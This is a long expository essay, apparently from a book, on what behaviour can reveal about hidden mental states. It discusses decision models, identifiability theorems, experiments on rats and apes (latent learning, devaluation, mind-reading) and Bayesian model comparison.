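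Current models of quick decisions are meant to explain both which response a person makes and how long she takes. Suppose she has to say whether a cloud of dots is moving left or right. In one type of model, evidence for each answer builds up in its own counter, and she gives the answer whose counter reaches a threshold first. How fast a counter grows depends on how clear the stimulus is, and how high the threshold is depends on how cautious she is. A bias towards one answer gives its counter a head start. Seeing the dots and pressing the button add to the total time.

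In the simplest such model, the linear ballistic accumulator, each counter grows at a steady rate during a trial, and the rates vary at random from trial to trial. Modellers usually assume that the rates follow a bell curve. Jones and Dzhafarov (2014) proved in *Unfalsifiability and Mutual Translatability of Major Modeling Schemes for Choice Reaction Time* that without some restriction of this kind, the model can fit any pattern of choices and response times.

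For example, suppose the threshold is 100 units, and ignore the time for seeing and pressing. If she answers "left" after 0.5 seconds, the model can say that the left counter grew at 200 units a second and the right one didn't grow. If she answers "right" after 0.8 seconds, the right counter grew at 125 units a second and the left one didn't grow. If we work out a pair of rates for every response in this way, and give each pair the probability of its response, the model fits perfectly, even if she only ever responds after exactly 0.4 or 0.9 seconds. But the growth rate of the winning counter is just 100 divided by the response time, so it only repeats what we observed, like the pressing state that exactly copied whether a rat would press its lever.

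Jones and Dzhafarov proved a similar result for the diffusion model, in which the evidence also fluctuates from moment to moment. Their proof makes those fluctuations negligible. They concluded that the models' predictions come from assumptions about distributions, which modellers had treated as technical details, rather than from the idea that evidence builds up to a threshold.

*The falsifiability of actual decision-making models* (2014) replies that the result isn't surprising, and that in more than half a century nobody had proposed such an infinitely flexible model. This is a fair defence of the models psychologists use, since models with a bell curve can fail and some have. But it doesn't address where the predictions come from. A successful prediction supports the combination of the bell curve and the assumption that evidence accumulates. If the prediction fails, a modeller can blame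 the curve and keep that assumption.

Assumptions about selective influence can also restrict the models. According to *Flexibility of Evidence-Accumulation Models under Practical Constraints*, the proof works only if modellers allow a request to hurry to change the growth rates. Suppose instead that the request only lowers the threshold, from 100 to 60. Every response time then shrinks by 40 per cent, so a response that would have taken 1 second takes 0.6. The faster counter still wins every time, so people who hurry should make no more errors than before. They do make more errors, which refutes this version whatever distribution the rates have. The usual model avoids the problem by giving the counters random head starts, which matter more when the threshold is low.

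Jones and Dzhafarov doubted that growth rates stay the same when people hurry. Hurrying may also change how people pay attention, which could alter the rates.

*The Quality of Response Time Data Inference* reports a blind test of such inferences. Seventeen teams analysed the same 14 data sets, each with two conditions. The organisers had varied how people did the task, for example how cautious they were, and the teams had to infer from the choices and response times what differed between the conditions. The teams reached similar conclusions with different methods, though their modelling choices had some effect, and many of the simpler methods were as accurate as the complex ones.

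This is good evidence that the models' quantities track real differences in how people do a task, but weaker evidence that each quantity measures only the process it is named after. The organisers knew which instructions they had given, but not which processes those instructions changed. If a request to hurry changed both the threshold and the growth rates, a team that detected both changes might have looked wrong. Boag (2025), in *An Expert Guide to Planning Experimental Tasks For Evidence Accumulation Modeling*, advises researchers to design tasks that match the assumptions of the model they will use, because valid inferences depend on that match.

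### Why a shared state can't make two answers disagree

Some restrictions have consequences that don't depend on the shape of any distribution. Suppose a person answers two yes/no questions, and "yes" then "no" is as common as "no" then "yes". A cognitivist proposes that a hidden mood affects both answers in the same way and fully explains the relation between them. In any given mood, then, each answer is "yes" with the same probability p, independently of the other.

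Such a mood can't produce a negative correlation, as Suppes and Zanotti proved. To see why, write E for the average over moods. Then

P(both "yes") = E(p²), and P("yes") = E(p) for each answer,

so P(both "yes") − P("yes")² = E(p²) − E(p)² = the variance of p, which can't be negative.

Suppose both answers are "yes" with probability 0.1, both are "no" with probability 0.1, and the two mixed outcomes have probability 0.4 each. Each answer is "yes" half the time, so E(p) is 0.5 and E(p²) must be at least 0.25. But E(p²) would have to be 0.1 to match the probability that both answers are "yes". No mood of this kind could produce the correlation of −0.6, regardless of how many moods there are or how often each occurs.

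The theorem also holds in the other direction. In Suppes and colleagues' version, if the correlation between interchangeable answers isn't negative, then a hidden state that treats them alike exists. So the correlation alone determines whether the hypothesis can be true.

The cognitivist can keep a hidden state by dropping either restriction. For example, she could propose two equally common moods. In one, the first answer is "yes" with probability 0.887 and the second with probability 0.113. In the other, the probabilities are swapped. The answers are again independent within each mood, and the model fits the table exactly. But she would have to explain why each mood makes "yes" more likely for one answer than for the other.

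She could instead accept that the answers influence each other. Suppes (1981), in *Some Remarks on Hidden Variables and the EPR Paradox*, preferred this option for pairs of particles in quantum physics whose measurements tend to be opposite. He identified four principles that can't all hold. Two describe the observations, which are interchangeable and negatively correlated. The other two are theoretical: given the hidden state, both observations have the same probabilities, and they are independent of each other. He would give up independence. He illustrated this with a coin toss, after which someone sends the result to the right and the opposite result to the left. Even an observer who knows the coin's exact bias learns the left-hand result by looking at the right-hand one. Similarly, people who want to seem balanced may say "no" because they have just said "yes".

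### When three observations identify the hidden classes

Behaviour can sometimes rule out a hidden state, or determine the parameters of a model that has one. A latent-variable model is identifiable if the distribution of the observations determines its parameters, except for how the hidden states are labelled.

Two kinds of observation, lateness and forgotten lunches, are too few to determine how often the employee next to the student house sleeps badly after a party. The model in which she has bad nights after 60 per cent of parties fits her manager's notes, but he would see the same figures if she slept badly after only half the parties and the probability of each mishap was about 0.536 after a bad night and 0.144 after a good one.

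Suppose he also records whether she dozes off in the morning meeting, and that dozing off has the same probabilities as the other two mishaps and is independent of them for a given kind of night. The two models still give the same probabilities for every pair of mishaps, but the first implies that all three occur on 7.5 per cent of mornings, and the second on 7.8 per cent. The third observation can therefore distinguish the models in principle, but if he used only how often all three occur together, he would need about 30,000 mornings for the difference to reach twice the standard error.

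Allman, Matias and Rhodes (2009), in *Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables*, show when this works in general, using a theorem that Joseph Kruskal had proved in the 1970s. Suppose everyone belongs to one of r hidden classes, and that three observations have κ₁, κ₂ and κ₃ possible values and are independent within each class. The class sizes and all the probabilities within each class are then generally identifiable if

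min(r, κ₁) + min(r, κ₂) + min(r, κ₃) ≥ 2r + 2.

With two classes and three yes/no observations, both sides equal 6, so the condition just holds. With three classes, the left side is still 6 but the right side is 8, so it fails. More observations help because the researcher can combine them into three groups and treat each group as one observation with more possible values. Five yes/no observations, in groups of two, two and one, give 3 + 3 + 2 = 8, which is enough for three classes. In general, 2⌈log₂ r⌉ + 1 yes/no observations are enough for r classes, where the brackets mean rounding up.

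A table of results can fail to determine a model's unknown numbers even when it contains more free numbers than the model has unknowns. Leo Goodman found this for a model with three hidden classes and four yes/no observations. The model has 14 unknowns and the table has 15 free numbers, but infinitely many sets of unknowns produce the same table.

The word "generally" allows for exceptions. For example, if two classes have identical probabilities for every observation, nobody can tell how many people belong to each. Allman and colleagues prove that numbers chosen at random have zero probability of producing such an exception. They add that this explains why researchers had used some of these models successfully for decades, although mathematicians had proved that the models weren't identifiable in the strict sense.

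Similar results hold for hidden Markov models. If the hidden state has r possible values and each observation has two, the probabilities for runs of 2r − 1 consecutive observations are generally enough to identify the model.

These theorems are consistent with the one on common causes, which shows that a hidden variable can account for any table if it has as many classes as there are possible outcomes. Three yes/no observations have eight possible outcomes, and eight classes are far more than the condition in these theorems allows. These theorems assume that the number of classes is known, and Allman and colleagues leave open how to find it.

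They also assume independence within each class. If running late makes the employee forget her lunch, the assumption is false, but the manager can still fit two classes and may get precise figures for classes that don't exist. Recording four kinds of mishap gives him some protection, because two classes then involve only nine unknown numbers while the table has 15 free ones, so the model can't fit most tables. Even if the model fits, the theorem doesn't show that the classes are nights of good and bad sleep rather than, say, mornings with and without a hangover.

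### Who has to justify the restrictions?

Anyone who infers a particular hidden process from behaviour has to defend the restrictions the inference relies on. Sternberg needed selective influence to conclude that people clean up the test digit before comparing it, so someone who doubts selective influence has no reason to accept the conclusion. It isn't enough to call the restrictions standard or convenient, as Jones and Dzhafarov's result shows for the bell curve.

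A critic can nearly always say that another process could have produced the same behaviour, because Anderson's construction supplies one, but a translation of someone else's model explains nothing that the original didn't. To make the objection serious, the critic has to name the restriction he rejects and say what else should follow. If he thinks that asking people to hurry changes how well they take in the stimulus, he can predict that they will also remember less about it afterwards, which both sides can test.

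Researchers can often test a restriction in a separate experiment. They can swap two questions to find out whether a mood affects the answers to both in the same way, or dictate the first answer to find out whether it influences the next. They can also fit a model's parameters in one condition and check whether the same values predict the results in another. These tests rest on different assumptions, so a mistake is less likely to go unnoticed in all of them.

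Behaviourists also need restrictions, such as the assumption that similar stimuli produce similar responses, because otherwise they can't use their tables to predict the response to a new stimulus. They have the advantage of being able to check their assumptions directly, because these concern things they can observe. Directly checking whether two answers are independent given a person's hidden mood would require knowing that mood.

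This extra risk allows the evidence to support a cognitivist's model. Sternberg's serial model predicted a straight line and could have been wrong, so finding one supports it, at least against the parallel models that predict a curve. The bare claim that some hidden state lies behind the responses is compatible with any result, so Sternberg's result doesn't support it.

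## What have experiments on animals and people shown?

Many cognitivists think experiments settled the question long ago. Nour, Liu and colleagues (2024) write in *Cognitive maps and schizophrenia* that behaviour "can strongly imply, and sometimes guarantee" certain inner representations. They call this a fatal blow to the behaviourist tenet that experimental psychology can't access cognitive states.

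No experiment can guarantee that a model of behaviour needs inner states, because a large enough table pairing histories with responses can match any theory of inner states. But an experiment can refute a particular rule about stimuli, responses and rewards. Four lines of experiment have refuted such rules, though each time someone offered a more elaborate rule that fitted the results.

### Learning a maze without food

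In the 1920s many stimulus-response theorists held that an animal learns a response because a reward follows it. On this view, a rat that finds no reward at the end of a maze should not learn the route. Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik tested this in 1930 with hungry rats in a maze of 14 T-shaped junctions, each with one dead end. Every rat ran the maze once a day for 17 days. One group always found food at the end, one never did, and one found it only from day 11.

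The rats in the third group made many wrong turns until they found food. Macmillan's *Latent learning of a maze* describes how, on day 12, after a single meal, they did as well as the rats that had eaten in the maze every day. Another Macmillan textbook chart, *Latent Learning*, suggests that they made slightly fewer errors from then on. One meal could hardly have strengthened the correct turn at 14 junctions as much as eleven meals had in the other group. Tolman and Honzik concluded that the rats had been learning the layout all along but had no reason to use it until there was food. Psychologists call this latent learning.

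Tolman concluded from such results that rats use a mental map. According to *Goals and Habits in the Brain* (2013), he caricatured the rat of stimulus-response theory as an animal that responds more and more "helplessly" to whatever stimuli it meets.

One reply from stimulus-response theorists was that the rats may have learned through reward, but the reward was too weak to make them show it. The rats that never found food also improved a little, and *Tell me why*, a paper on episodic memory, attributes this to the small reward of getting out of the maze.

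A more important reply came from Kenneth Spence, who worked in Hull's tradition. According to UTEP's *Kenneth Spence*, a teaching page from the University of Texas at El Paso, he held that reward doesn't create habits at all. It changes incentive, which is how strongly the animal is drawn to the outcome. Hull had also added incentive to his later theory, in which the tendency to respond was roughly

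drive × habit × incentive.

Suppose a hungry rat has a drive of 1 and a habit of turning correctly with a strength of 0.8. If food raises its incentive from 0.1 to 1, its tendency to turn correctly rises overnight from 0.08 to 0.8 without any change in the habit.

This leaves the question of why correct turns would become stronger habits than wrong ones if neither leads to food. Edwin Guthrie thought a stimulus and a response become linked simply by occurring together. A rat that enters a dead end has to come back out, so it always ends up leaving the junction by the correct path. Tolman objected in *A Reply to Professor Guthrie* (1938) that in latent learning the animals learn before they make appreciably more correct responses.

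Spence and Ronald Lippitt looked for a test on which the two sides would predict different results. They let thirsty rats that weren't hungry explore a Y-shaped maze with water in one arm and food in the other, and then made them hungry instead of thirsty. A rat with a map of the maze should have gone to the food, but these rats kept choosing the side where they had found water. In some other experiments, rats explored while neither hungry nor thirsty, and they later chose correctly. By the early 1950s the results were so variable that some psychologists were discouraged, and Howard Kendler thought no experiment could resolve the issue.

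*Behaviorism, latent learning, and cognitive maps* (Jensen, 2006) reviewed 48 introductory textbooks published between 1948 and 2004. Common errors included the claims that behavioural theories couldn't account for latent learning and that Tolman's cognitive map was the only explanation for it.

### What the rats did while they explored

What an animal learns also depends on how it explores. In an experiment by Harry Karn and Norman Munn, some rats explored a maze until they reached the place where food would later be. Others explored for the same amount of time, but the experimenters removed them from wherever they were. The first group learned the route to the food faster, and the second still did better than rats that hadn't explored.

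Robert Sutherland and a colleague found something similar with rats that had to swim to a hidden platform. Rats that had earlier stood on a platform in the wrong place were slower at first than rats new to the pool, but they soon overtook the new rats once they had found the correct place.

In *Accounting for sensitivity of latent learning to behavioral statistics with successor representations*, Menezes, Zeng and Cheng (2026) explain these results with a successor representation, which stores neither habits nor a full map. For each place and action, it stores how often the animal can expect to visit every other place afterwards, giving later visits less weight.

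Suppose an animal always walks from A to B to C, and each step of delay reduces a visit's weight by a tenth. Starting from A, the expected weighted visits are 1 to A, 0.9 to B and 0.81 to C. If food worth 5 units now appears at C, the value of A immediately becomes 0.81 × 5 = 4.05, although the animal has never walked from A to food. If the animal had usually wandered off before reaching C, the number stored for C would be smaller, and so would the value of A.

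Menezes and colleagues gave simulated agents 50 unrewarded trials and then 50 rewarded ones. Agents whose exploration ended where the reward would later be learned fastest, as the rats had. But the programmers also made those agents rehearse staying at the goal, to imitate the time a rat spends shut in the goal box, and this may have contributed to their advantage. The model was also written long after the experiments. However, it further predicts that doors which stop an animal turning back should help it learn more from exploring, particularly when it later has little time to reach the food.

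A behaviourist could accept this model, since it stores predictions about observable places, but would have to give up the rule that animals learn only from reward.

### A shortcut that rarely appears

If a rat took a route it had never used, that would be better evidence of a map. In 1946 Tolman, Benbow Ritchie and Donald Kalish trained 56 rats to reach food by a winding path, then blocked the path and offered them 18 straight ones that fanned out. Of the 53 rats that made a choice, 19 took the path that led close to where the food had been, and nine took the next most popular path.

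The rats might simply have walked towards the light, since a lamp stood behind the food during training. A larger problem with the result is that most experiments have not found it. *Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on* (Duvelle and Grieves, 2026) collected 13 published studies containing 47 experiments with rats, monkeys and people. The shortcut was more popular than chance would predict in only 17 per cent of the experiments. In 32 per cent, subjects favoured paths next to the one they had learned, and in 26 per cent they showed no preference.

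Walking towards the light was no better an explanation, accounting for the choices in only 6 per cent of the experiments. Duvelle and Grieves also found that Tolman's team had scored the original experiment in a peculiar way. The team excluded the six leftmost paths, which led away from the food, and counted a rat's second choice if it first chose one of them. Even so, no single feature of the method explains why the original result was so strong.

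These failures remove one of the most famous arguments for cognitive maps, but they don't refute the idea. There is other evidence for it, including recordings from the brain.

### Spoiling the food

*Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation* (Adams and Dickinson, 1981) reported two experiments that better test Tolman's question about what a rat expects at the end of the maze. Hungry rats earned one food by pressing a lever and received a second food whatever they did. The experimenters then put the lever out of reach and turned each rat against one of the foods by making the rat ill after it ate that food. Finally, they returned the lever, but pressing it no longer produced anything.

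Rats earned one food by pressing a lever and got another free. Those that later came to dislike the earned food pressed less than those that came to dislike the free food, although both groups had been ill and pressing had never led to anything unpleasant. If a reward only strengthened the link between the lever and pressing, the rat would have no record of which food it had earned, and coming to dislike that food later shouldn't reduce its pressing. The natural conclusion is that the rat knows what pressing produces and no longer wants it.

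Half a century earlier, Hull had described a way to avoid this conclusion. UTEP's *Clark Hull* explains that a rat used to finding food at the end of a maze starts to chew and salivate before it gets there. These small movements produce sensations, which can act as stimuli for what the rat does next. On this account, the sight of the lever would make the rat begin to chew as if it were eating the pellet. Because the feel of that chewing has been linked to recoiling since the illness, the rat would recoil from the lever without expecting anything.

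This explanation had passed some surprising tests, though it sounds contrived. In 1933 Tolman trained rats to run to a food box, then placed them directly in the box and gave them a shock. He expected them to refuse to return, but each rat "dashed off gaily" and ran straight back in. Neal Miller, a student of Hull's theory, argued in 1935 that the shock would slow rats down if reaching and using the food box required distinctive movements. He built boxes that required such movements, and the shock then had the effect Tolman had expected.

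In 1963, Harry Fowler and Miller compared rats that ran to a food box and were shocked on either the front or the hind paws. A shock to the front paws makes a rat jump back, while a shock to the hind paws makes it leap forward. If anticipating the food box brings on part of the rat's reaction to the shock, rats shocked on the front paws should run to the box more slowly and those shocked on the hind paws should run faster. Fowler and Miller found both effects. An expectation of pain would not by itself explain why the second group ran faster.

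A 1996 experiment by Dickinson and colleagues was harder for Hull's mechanism to explain. Rats could push a single pole left for one food or right for another. After they had eaten their fill of one food, they pushed less in the direction that had produced it. The rats saw the same pole before either push, so any chewing it set off can't explain why they preferred one direction. A defender of Hull can reply that beginning to push left feels different from beginning to push right, and that each feeling sets off its own kind of chewing. The theory then needs a separate hidden response for each expectation that a cognitivist would propose.

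In 2007 Kerfoot, Agarwal, Lee and Holland played rats a tone and ran sugar water into their mouths. The rats later became ill after receiving the sugar on its own. When they next heard the tone, with plain water in place of sugar, they gaped, as rats do at a taste they have learned to dislike. Until then these rats had never gaped at the tone or the sugar, and they hadn't tasted the sugar since falling ill. Hull's mechanism can only pass on a response the animal has already made. It could still explain the result if the illness itself had made the rats gape, which observers could check by watching rats while they are ill.

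So the evidence favours the view that rats represent something about the food, but it doesn't show that most of their behaviour depends on such knowledge. In a dozen experiments from one laboratory, rats that would eat almost none of a spoiled food still often went to the food cup when they heard or saw the signal for it. Adams found in 1982 that spoiling the food reduced lever pressing in rats that had earned it 100 times but had no detectable effect on rats that had earned it 500 times.

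Psychologists now use the test to distinguish goal-directed actions, which change when the outcome loses its value, from habits, which don't. Habits are more common when pressing faster brings little extra food. The old rule that reward merely strengthens a response therefore still describes some behaviour. How much human behaviour it describes is uncertain, since Sanne de Wit and colleagues reported in 2018 that five attempts to create habits through long training had failed.

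### Planning and habit in a two-step game

The same distinction appears in reinforcement learning, the mathematical study of learning from reward. As Nour and colleagues explain, a model-free learner stores how much reward each action has brought in each situation, much as stimulus-response theorists supposed. A model-based learner stores how situations lead to one another and uses this to plan.

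In 2011 Nathaniel Daw and colleagues described a game meant to separate the two. Seventeen people played 201 trials each. On each trial, the player first chose between two symbols, A and B. A usually led to the first of two screens and B to the second, but 30 per cent of the time the choice led to the other screen. On the screen that appeared, the player chose between two more symbols, each of which might pay money. The chance that a symbol would pay drifted slowly, so players had to keep learning.

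The unusual trials help distinguish habit from planning. Suppose someone chooses A, lands unexpectedly on the second screen and wins. A simple habit would lead her to choose A again, because A was followed by money, but if she plans, she should choose B, which is more likely to lead back to the second screen.

| What happened after choosing A | Simple habit | Planning |
|---|---|---|
| Usual screen, win | Choose A | Choose A |
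| Unusual screen, win | Choose A | Choose B |
| Usual screen, no win | Choose B | Choose B |
| Unusual screen, no win | Choose B | Choose A |

The players repeated their first choice more often after a win, as they would if they were acting from habit. But the size of the increase depended on whether the usual screen had appeared, as it would if they were planning. Daw and colleagues concluded that people combine habit and planning. The game became very popular, and experimenters adapted it for rats and mice.

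Thomas Akam, Rui Costa and Peter Dayan showed in 2015 that a habit could produce the planner's pattern if the learner treated the result of the last trial as part of the present stimulus. Suppose one screen pays 80 per cent of the time and the other 20 per cent, and they only occasionally swap. After a win on the second screen, the chance that it is currently the good one is 80 per cent, if the learner has nothing else to go on. B leads there 70 per cent of the time, so the chance of winning with B is

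0.7 × (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2) + 0.3 × (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8) = 0.572.

The chance of reward with A is only 0.428. A learner that knows nothing about where A and B lead will therefore find by trial and error that B is rewarded more often after a win on the second screen, and A more often after a failure there. Four such habits, one for each combination of screen and result, reproduce the planning column of the table.

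This works best in the versions designed for animals, where one screen is often clearly better for a while and the subjects practise for thousands of trials. In Daw's original game, the last result is a much weaker guide to which first choice is better. Akam and colleagues also showed that the usual analysis could make even a plain habit look partly like planning.

Changing where the first choices lead can separate the accounts. If A starts leading mostly to the second screen, the habit "after a win on the second screen, choose B" becomes wrong. A planner who notices the change can adjust without learning four new habits. Akam and colleagues used such reversals in a version for mice published in 2021, and fixed habits could not explain how the mice adapted. A still richer habit, with recent transitions included in the stimulus, might explain it.

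In 2024 Marta Blanco-Pozo, Akam and Mark Walton reported that mice in a version of the task without reversals seemed to use a strategy between habit and planning. The mice behaved as if they inferred from recent wins and losses which side was currently good, and had a fixed preference for what to do in each case. This strategy required a hidden state to summarise the recent past, but the mice didn't have to think ahead.

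In 2020, Carolina Feher da Silva and Todd Hare raised a different problem. They suspected that many people who seemed to mix planning with habit were planning with a wrong idea of the game. For example, a player might believe that symbol A is unlucky and spoils her chances on whichever screen follows. After a win she thinks better of A, even if it led to the unusual screen, so she chooses it again. Simulated players with such mistaken beliefs planned every move, yet the standard analysis indicated that they had habits.

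Feher da Silva and Hare therefore explained the game to a few dozen people through stories. In one, the player flies on a magic carpet to one of two mountains, and the wind sometimes blows the carpet to the other. The probabilities and payments are the same as in the ordinary game, but the wind gives an obvious reason for the unusual trips. People who heard the stories planned almost all the time, whereas data from more than 200 people given ordinary instructions showed a much clearer sign of habit. In 2023 the same researchers and others reported that clearer instructions also reduced the mental effort of the task, which is unexpected if planning takes much more effort than habit.

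This weakens the evidence that people are using habits in the game and makes group differences harder to interpret. Nour and colleagues cite findings that people with schizophrenia do less model-based planning, but some of that difference could reflect how well participants understood the instructions.

A behaviourist can count the instructions as another stimulus, and must do so if s includes everything the person has heard. But no player had previously won money by allowing for wind on magic carpets. To predict the effect of a new story, the behaviourist needs a rule about what sentences mean to people, which is much harder to write than a rule about the last win.

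### Do apes read minds or behaviour?

In experiments published in 2000, Brian Hare and colleagues had two chimpanzees compete for food. The lower-ranking animal preferred food that a barrier hid from its rival. One explanation is that it knew what its rival could see. Daniel Povinelli replied that it might only have known how dominant chimpanzees behave, for instance that they go for food when nothing stands between the food and their eyes.

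The philosopher Robert Lurz calls this the logical problem. To work out that a rival sees the food, the ape has to use something observable, such as the direction of the rival's eyes. But if the ape can infer from that cue what the rival sees, and from that what the rival will do, it could also predict the behaviour directly from the cue. Povinelli and Derek Penn raised this objection to a series of experiments.

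An ape predicting another animal's behaviour is in the psychologist's position. Summing a mind-reading ape's predictions over the other animal's possible mental states gives the same predictions a behaviour-reading ape would make, as in the example of the employee's sleep. An experimenter can't tell a mind-reading ape from a behaviour-reading one by varying only cues whose consequences the ape has seen before.

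Several researchers, including Cecilia Heyes and Povinelli, had therefore proposed experiments in which the ape learns something about a new object only from its own visual experience. In 2019 Fumihiro Kano and colleagues ran such a test with about fifty chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans. The apes first became familiar with a barrier that looked opaque from a distance. Up close, it was opaque for some apes and see-through for others.

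All the apes then watched films in which an actor saw where an object went and stepped behind such a barrier. While he was behind it, somebody moved the object. The actor came out to search for it, and an eye tracker recorded where the apes looked before he reached. Apes that knew the barrier as opaque tended to look towards the place where the actor had last seen the object, as if they expected him to make a mistake, but apes that knew it as see-through did not.

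Both groups watched the same films, and neither had previously seen anyone behave behind this barrier. The result is therefore evidence against any rule learned only by watching what others do after particular visible cues. An ape had to apply its own visual experience with the barrier to somebody else.

Lurz had already described a reply to such experiments. An ape that looks through a barrier may learn that the barrier doesn't block a direct line from eyes to objects. It could then apply the familiar rule that agents look for things where they last had a direct line to them. The ape needs the spatial concept of an unobstructed line, but no concept of seeing.

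This reply fits the results, but it requires the ape to classify the barrier by a property that isn't visible in the film, keep track of when the actor had a clear line of sight to the object, and use the object's old location to predict where the actor will search. Lurz's behaviour-reader is far more sophisticated than the one that associates a face with an action. The mind-reading account may need fewer separate links, but whether that makes it simpler depends on how we count them.

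In an earlier film experiment, apes had also anticipated that an actor with a false belief would search in the wrong place. Barton and Barrett (2025), in *Embodied cognitive evolution and the limits of convergence*, mention this among the best-known findings on animal cognition. Heyes suggested a simpler explanation, that colours and movements in the film had drawn the apes' attention and memory to that place without any prediction about an agent. Christopher Krupenye and colleagues tested this in 2017 with films in which an inanimate shape replaced the actor but moved in similar ways. The apes no longer looked in advance at the corresponding place, which is evidence against Heyes's explanation.

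The newest experiments measure actions instead of glances. Luke Townrow and Krupenye reported in 2025 that three bonobos pointed to hidden food more often, and sooner, when their human partner hadn't seen where it was. Pointing is a clearer sign than a brief look, which matters because several laboratories have failed to repeat similar eye-tracking results with human toddlers. But a bonobo could follow the rule "point when the partner has had no direct line of sight to the food", so the experiment doesn't solve the logical problem.

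Barton and Barrett think the question itself is flawed. They argue that results consistent with inner representations can't rule out other explanations, and that researchers keep changing what would count as proof. They would prefer comparative psychologists to study how an animal's senses and movements guide what it does. Their first argument is correct, but it applies equally to rules about lines of gaze, because an experiment consistent with such a rule doesn't show that any ape follows it.

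### Who predicted what?

Researchers can always write a richer rule after an experiment, but a rule deserves more credit if they used it to predict a result that the other side didn't expect.

The replies differ a great deal by this standard. Hull and Spence revised their accounts of reward after Tolman's experiments, so their formula didn't predict latent learning in advance. Suppes had already treated a rat's last turn as a stimulus in 1969, and Akam and colleagues later treated the last result in the two-step game the same way. But they did so four years after Daw's results, and they meant it as a warning about interpretation rather than a theory of what people do.

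Hull's theory of the chewing rat did much better. Miller used it to predict when a shock would change a rat's behaviour, and with Fowler he used it to explain why some rats ran faster towards the place where they had been shocked. The theory could have failed those tests. It also makes a genuine claim about a bodily process, so the gaping rats could count against it.

Lurz stated his reply before Kano's experiment, but its predictions come from the theory it opposes. To decide which line-of-gaze rule an ape follows, we first ask what the ape would expect if it understood seeing, and then write a rule that makes the same predictions. The rule would be much more persuasive if a version of it made a surprising prediction that the theory does not, such as that apes would be fooled where a mind-reader would not be.

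The cognitivist record is also mixed. Tolman wrongly expected his shocked rats to stay away from the food box, and most later experimenters didn't reproduce his finding that rats take a shortcut. A mental map or an expectation predicts very little without a rule about when the animal will use it, and cognitivists, too, can add that rule after seeing the result.

Kacelnik, Vasconcelos and Monteiro (2022), in *Testing cognitive models of decision-making*, describe a cognitive model that is specific enough to test. Starlings learned about coloured keys that delivered food after different delays. The keys appeared one at a time, with delays of 5 and 10 seconds in one setting and 10 and 20 seconds in another. When the birds later had to choose between the two 10-second keys, they preferred the one from the setting with the 20-second key, where it had been the faster of the two. Kacelnik and colleagues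 infer that a bird attaches a value to each key while learning about it, rather than comparing delays when it chooses.

In their model, each key triggers its own response, and the bird makes whichever response is ready first. A bird's choices can therefore be calculated from how quickly it pecked each key when that key appeared alone, before the bird has faced any choice. The calculated preferences were close to the real ones.

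Kacelnik and colleagues accept that including unobservable values makes their theory somewhat less simple. A behaviourist could avoid this by keeping the calculation and dropping the values, because both the pecking times and the choices are observable. The resulting rule would predict choices well, though the idea of where to look for it came from the cognitive model.

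## Can simplicity or predictive accuracy decide between the accounts?

A behaviourist who keeps Kacelnik's calculation for the starlings but drops the values has a theory that makes exactly the same predictions as the original. Many scientists would prefer her version because it is simpler. Bayes's rule shows where such a preference could come in. For two theories A and B,

P(A | data) / P(B | data) = [P(A) / P(B)] × [P(data | A) / P(data | B)].

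The first ratio on the right compares how probable the theories were before anyone collected the data, and the second is the Bayes factor. If every possible observation is equally probable under both theories, the Bayes factor is always 1, so someone who thought A twice as probable as B before seeing the data should still think so afterwards.

Simplicity can then matter only through the prior probabilities. In 1921 Dorothy Wrinch and Harold Jeffreys proposed giving simpler equations higher priors. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science entry on Ockham's razor mentions Karl Popper's objection that simpler theories are often less probable than complex ones. For example, every straight line is a parabola whose squared term is zero, so "the relation is a straight line" can't be more probable than "the relation is a parabola of some kind".

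One appeal to simplicity is safe. "The birds' choices follow this formula" is at least as probable as "the birds' choices follow this formula and the birds attach values to the keys", because the second statement adds a claim to the first. The philosopher Elliott Sober (2018), in *Ockham's Razor and Chimpanzee Mind-Reading*, calls this a razor of silence. Without evidence for the extra claim, we may stay agnostic about it. Under a razor of denial, we would reject the claim, but the comparison of probabilities gives no reason to do that. Skinner's argument used the razor of silence. In 1953 he allowed that an inner state might help explain how a response depends on a stimulus, but pointed out that it couldn't change that dependence.

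### What an open table loses

Rival models in actual research are rarely equivalent in this way, because they have parameters that researchers must estimate, and some models are more flexible than others. To calculate a Bayes factor for such models, we need the marginal likelihood of each, which is the probability of the data averaged over all possible parameter values, with more weight on values that were more plausible before the data were seen.

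Suppose an experimenter makes a rat thirsty in four ways: withholding water, feeding it dry food, giving it salt, and keeping it in a hot room. After each treatment, the rat has 10 chances to press a lever for water. One model is an open table, in which each treatment has its own probability of pressing and every value from 0 to 1 is equally plausible. Every count of presses from 0 to 10 then has the same probability, 1/11, so any particular set of four counts has probability (1/11)⁴, or 1 in 14,641.

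In a second model, all four treatments put the rat in the same state of thirst, so it presses with the same probability after each. That probability could again be anything from 0 to 1. Write C(n, k) for the number of ways to choose k things out of n, and K for the total number of presses. The marginal likelihood of the counts k₁, k₂, k₃ and k₄ is

C(10, k₁) × C(10, k₂) × C(10, k₃) × C(10, k₄) / [41 × C(40, K)].

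If the rat presses seven times after every treatment, the probability of those counts under the thirst model is about 1 in 1,100, and the Bayes factor favours the thirst model over the table by about 13 to 1. If the counts are 2, 9, 5 and 8, their probability under the thirst model is about 1 in 505,000, and the Bayes factor favours the table by about 34 to 1.

With its entries filled in, the table can match either result perfectly. It does badly in the first case because it had given the same probability to each of the 14,640 other possible results.

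These figures depend on which parameter values seemed plausible beforehand, and a behaviourist doesn't have to treat them all as equally plausible. If she had written 0.7 in all four rows before the experiment, the probability of four sevens would have been about 1 in 197, which is higher than under the thirst model. Bayes's rule favours theories that correctly predict a narrow range of results, whether or not they include a hidden state.

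### Twenty links or nine

In 1959 Neal Miller, who had tested Hull's theory on shocked rats, used thirst to show how an inner state could simplify a stimulus-response theory. Suppose four treatments each affect five of a rat's responses: pressing a lever, running to the spout, drinking, accepting bitter water, and crossing an electrified grid to reach water. A theory without an inner state needs a link for every pair of treatment and response, which makes 4 × 5 = 20 links. If the treatments all act through thirst, 4 + 5 = 9 are enough. The saving depends on the numbers, since two treatments and two responses need four links either way.

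The psychologist Andrew Whiten applied this argument to apes in the 1990s. An ape may have several ways of telling that a rival knows where some food is, and the rival may act on that knowledge in several ways. The ape has far fewer links to learn if it groups all those situations under one intervening variable than if it connects each situation to each action. Whiten suggested that an ape with such a variable is reading minds and not just behaviour. Hoffman (2003) observes in *A Reading of Andrew Whiten's When Does Smart Behavior-Reading Become Mind-Reading* that some behaviourist explanation can still replace the mentalist one at every level, even where the mentalist one is more economical.

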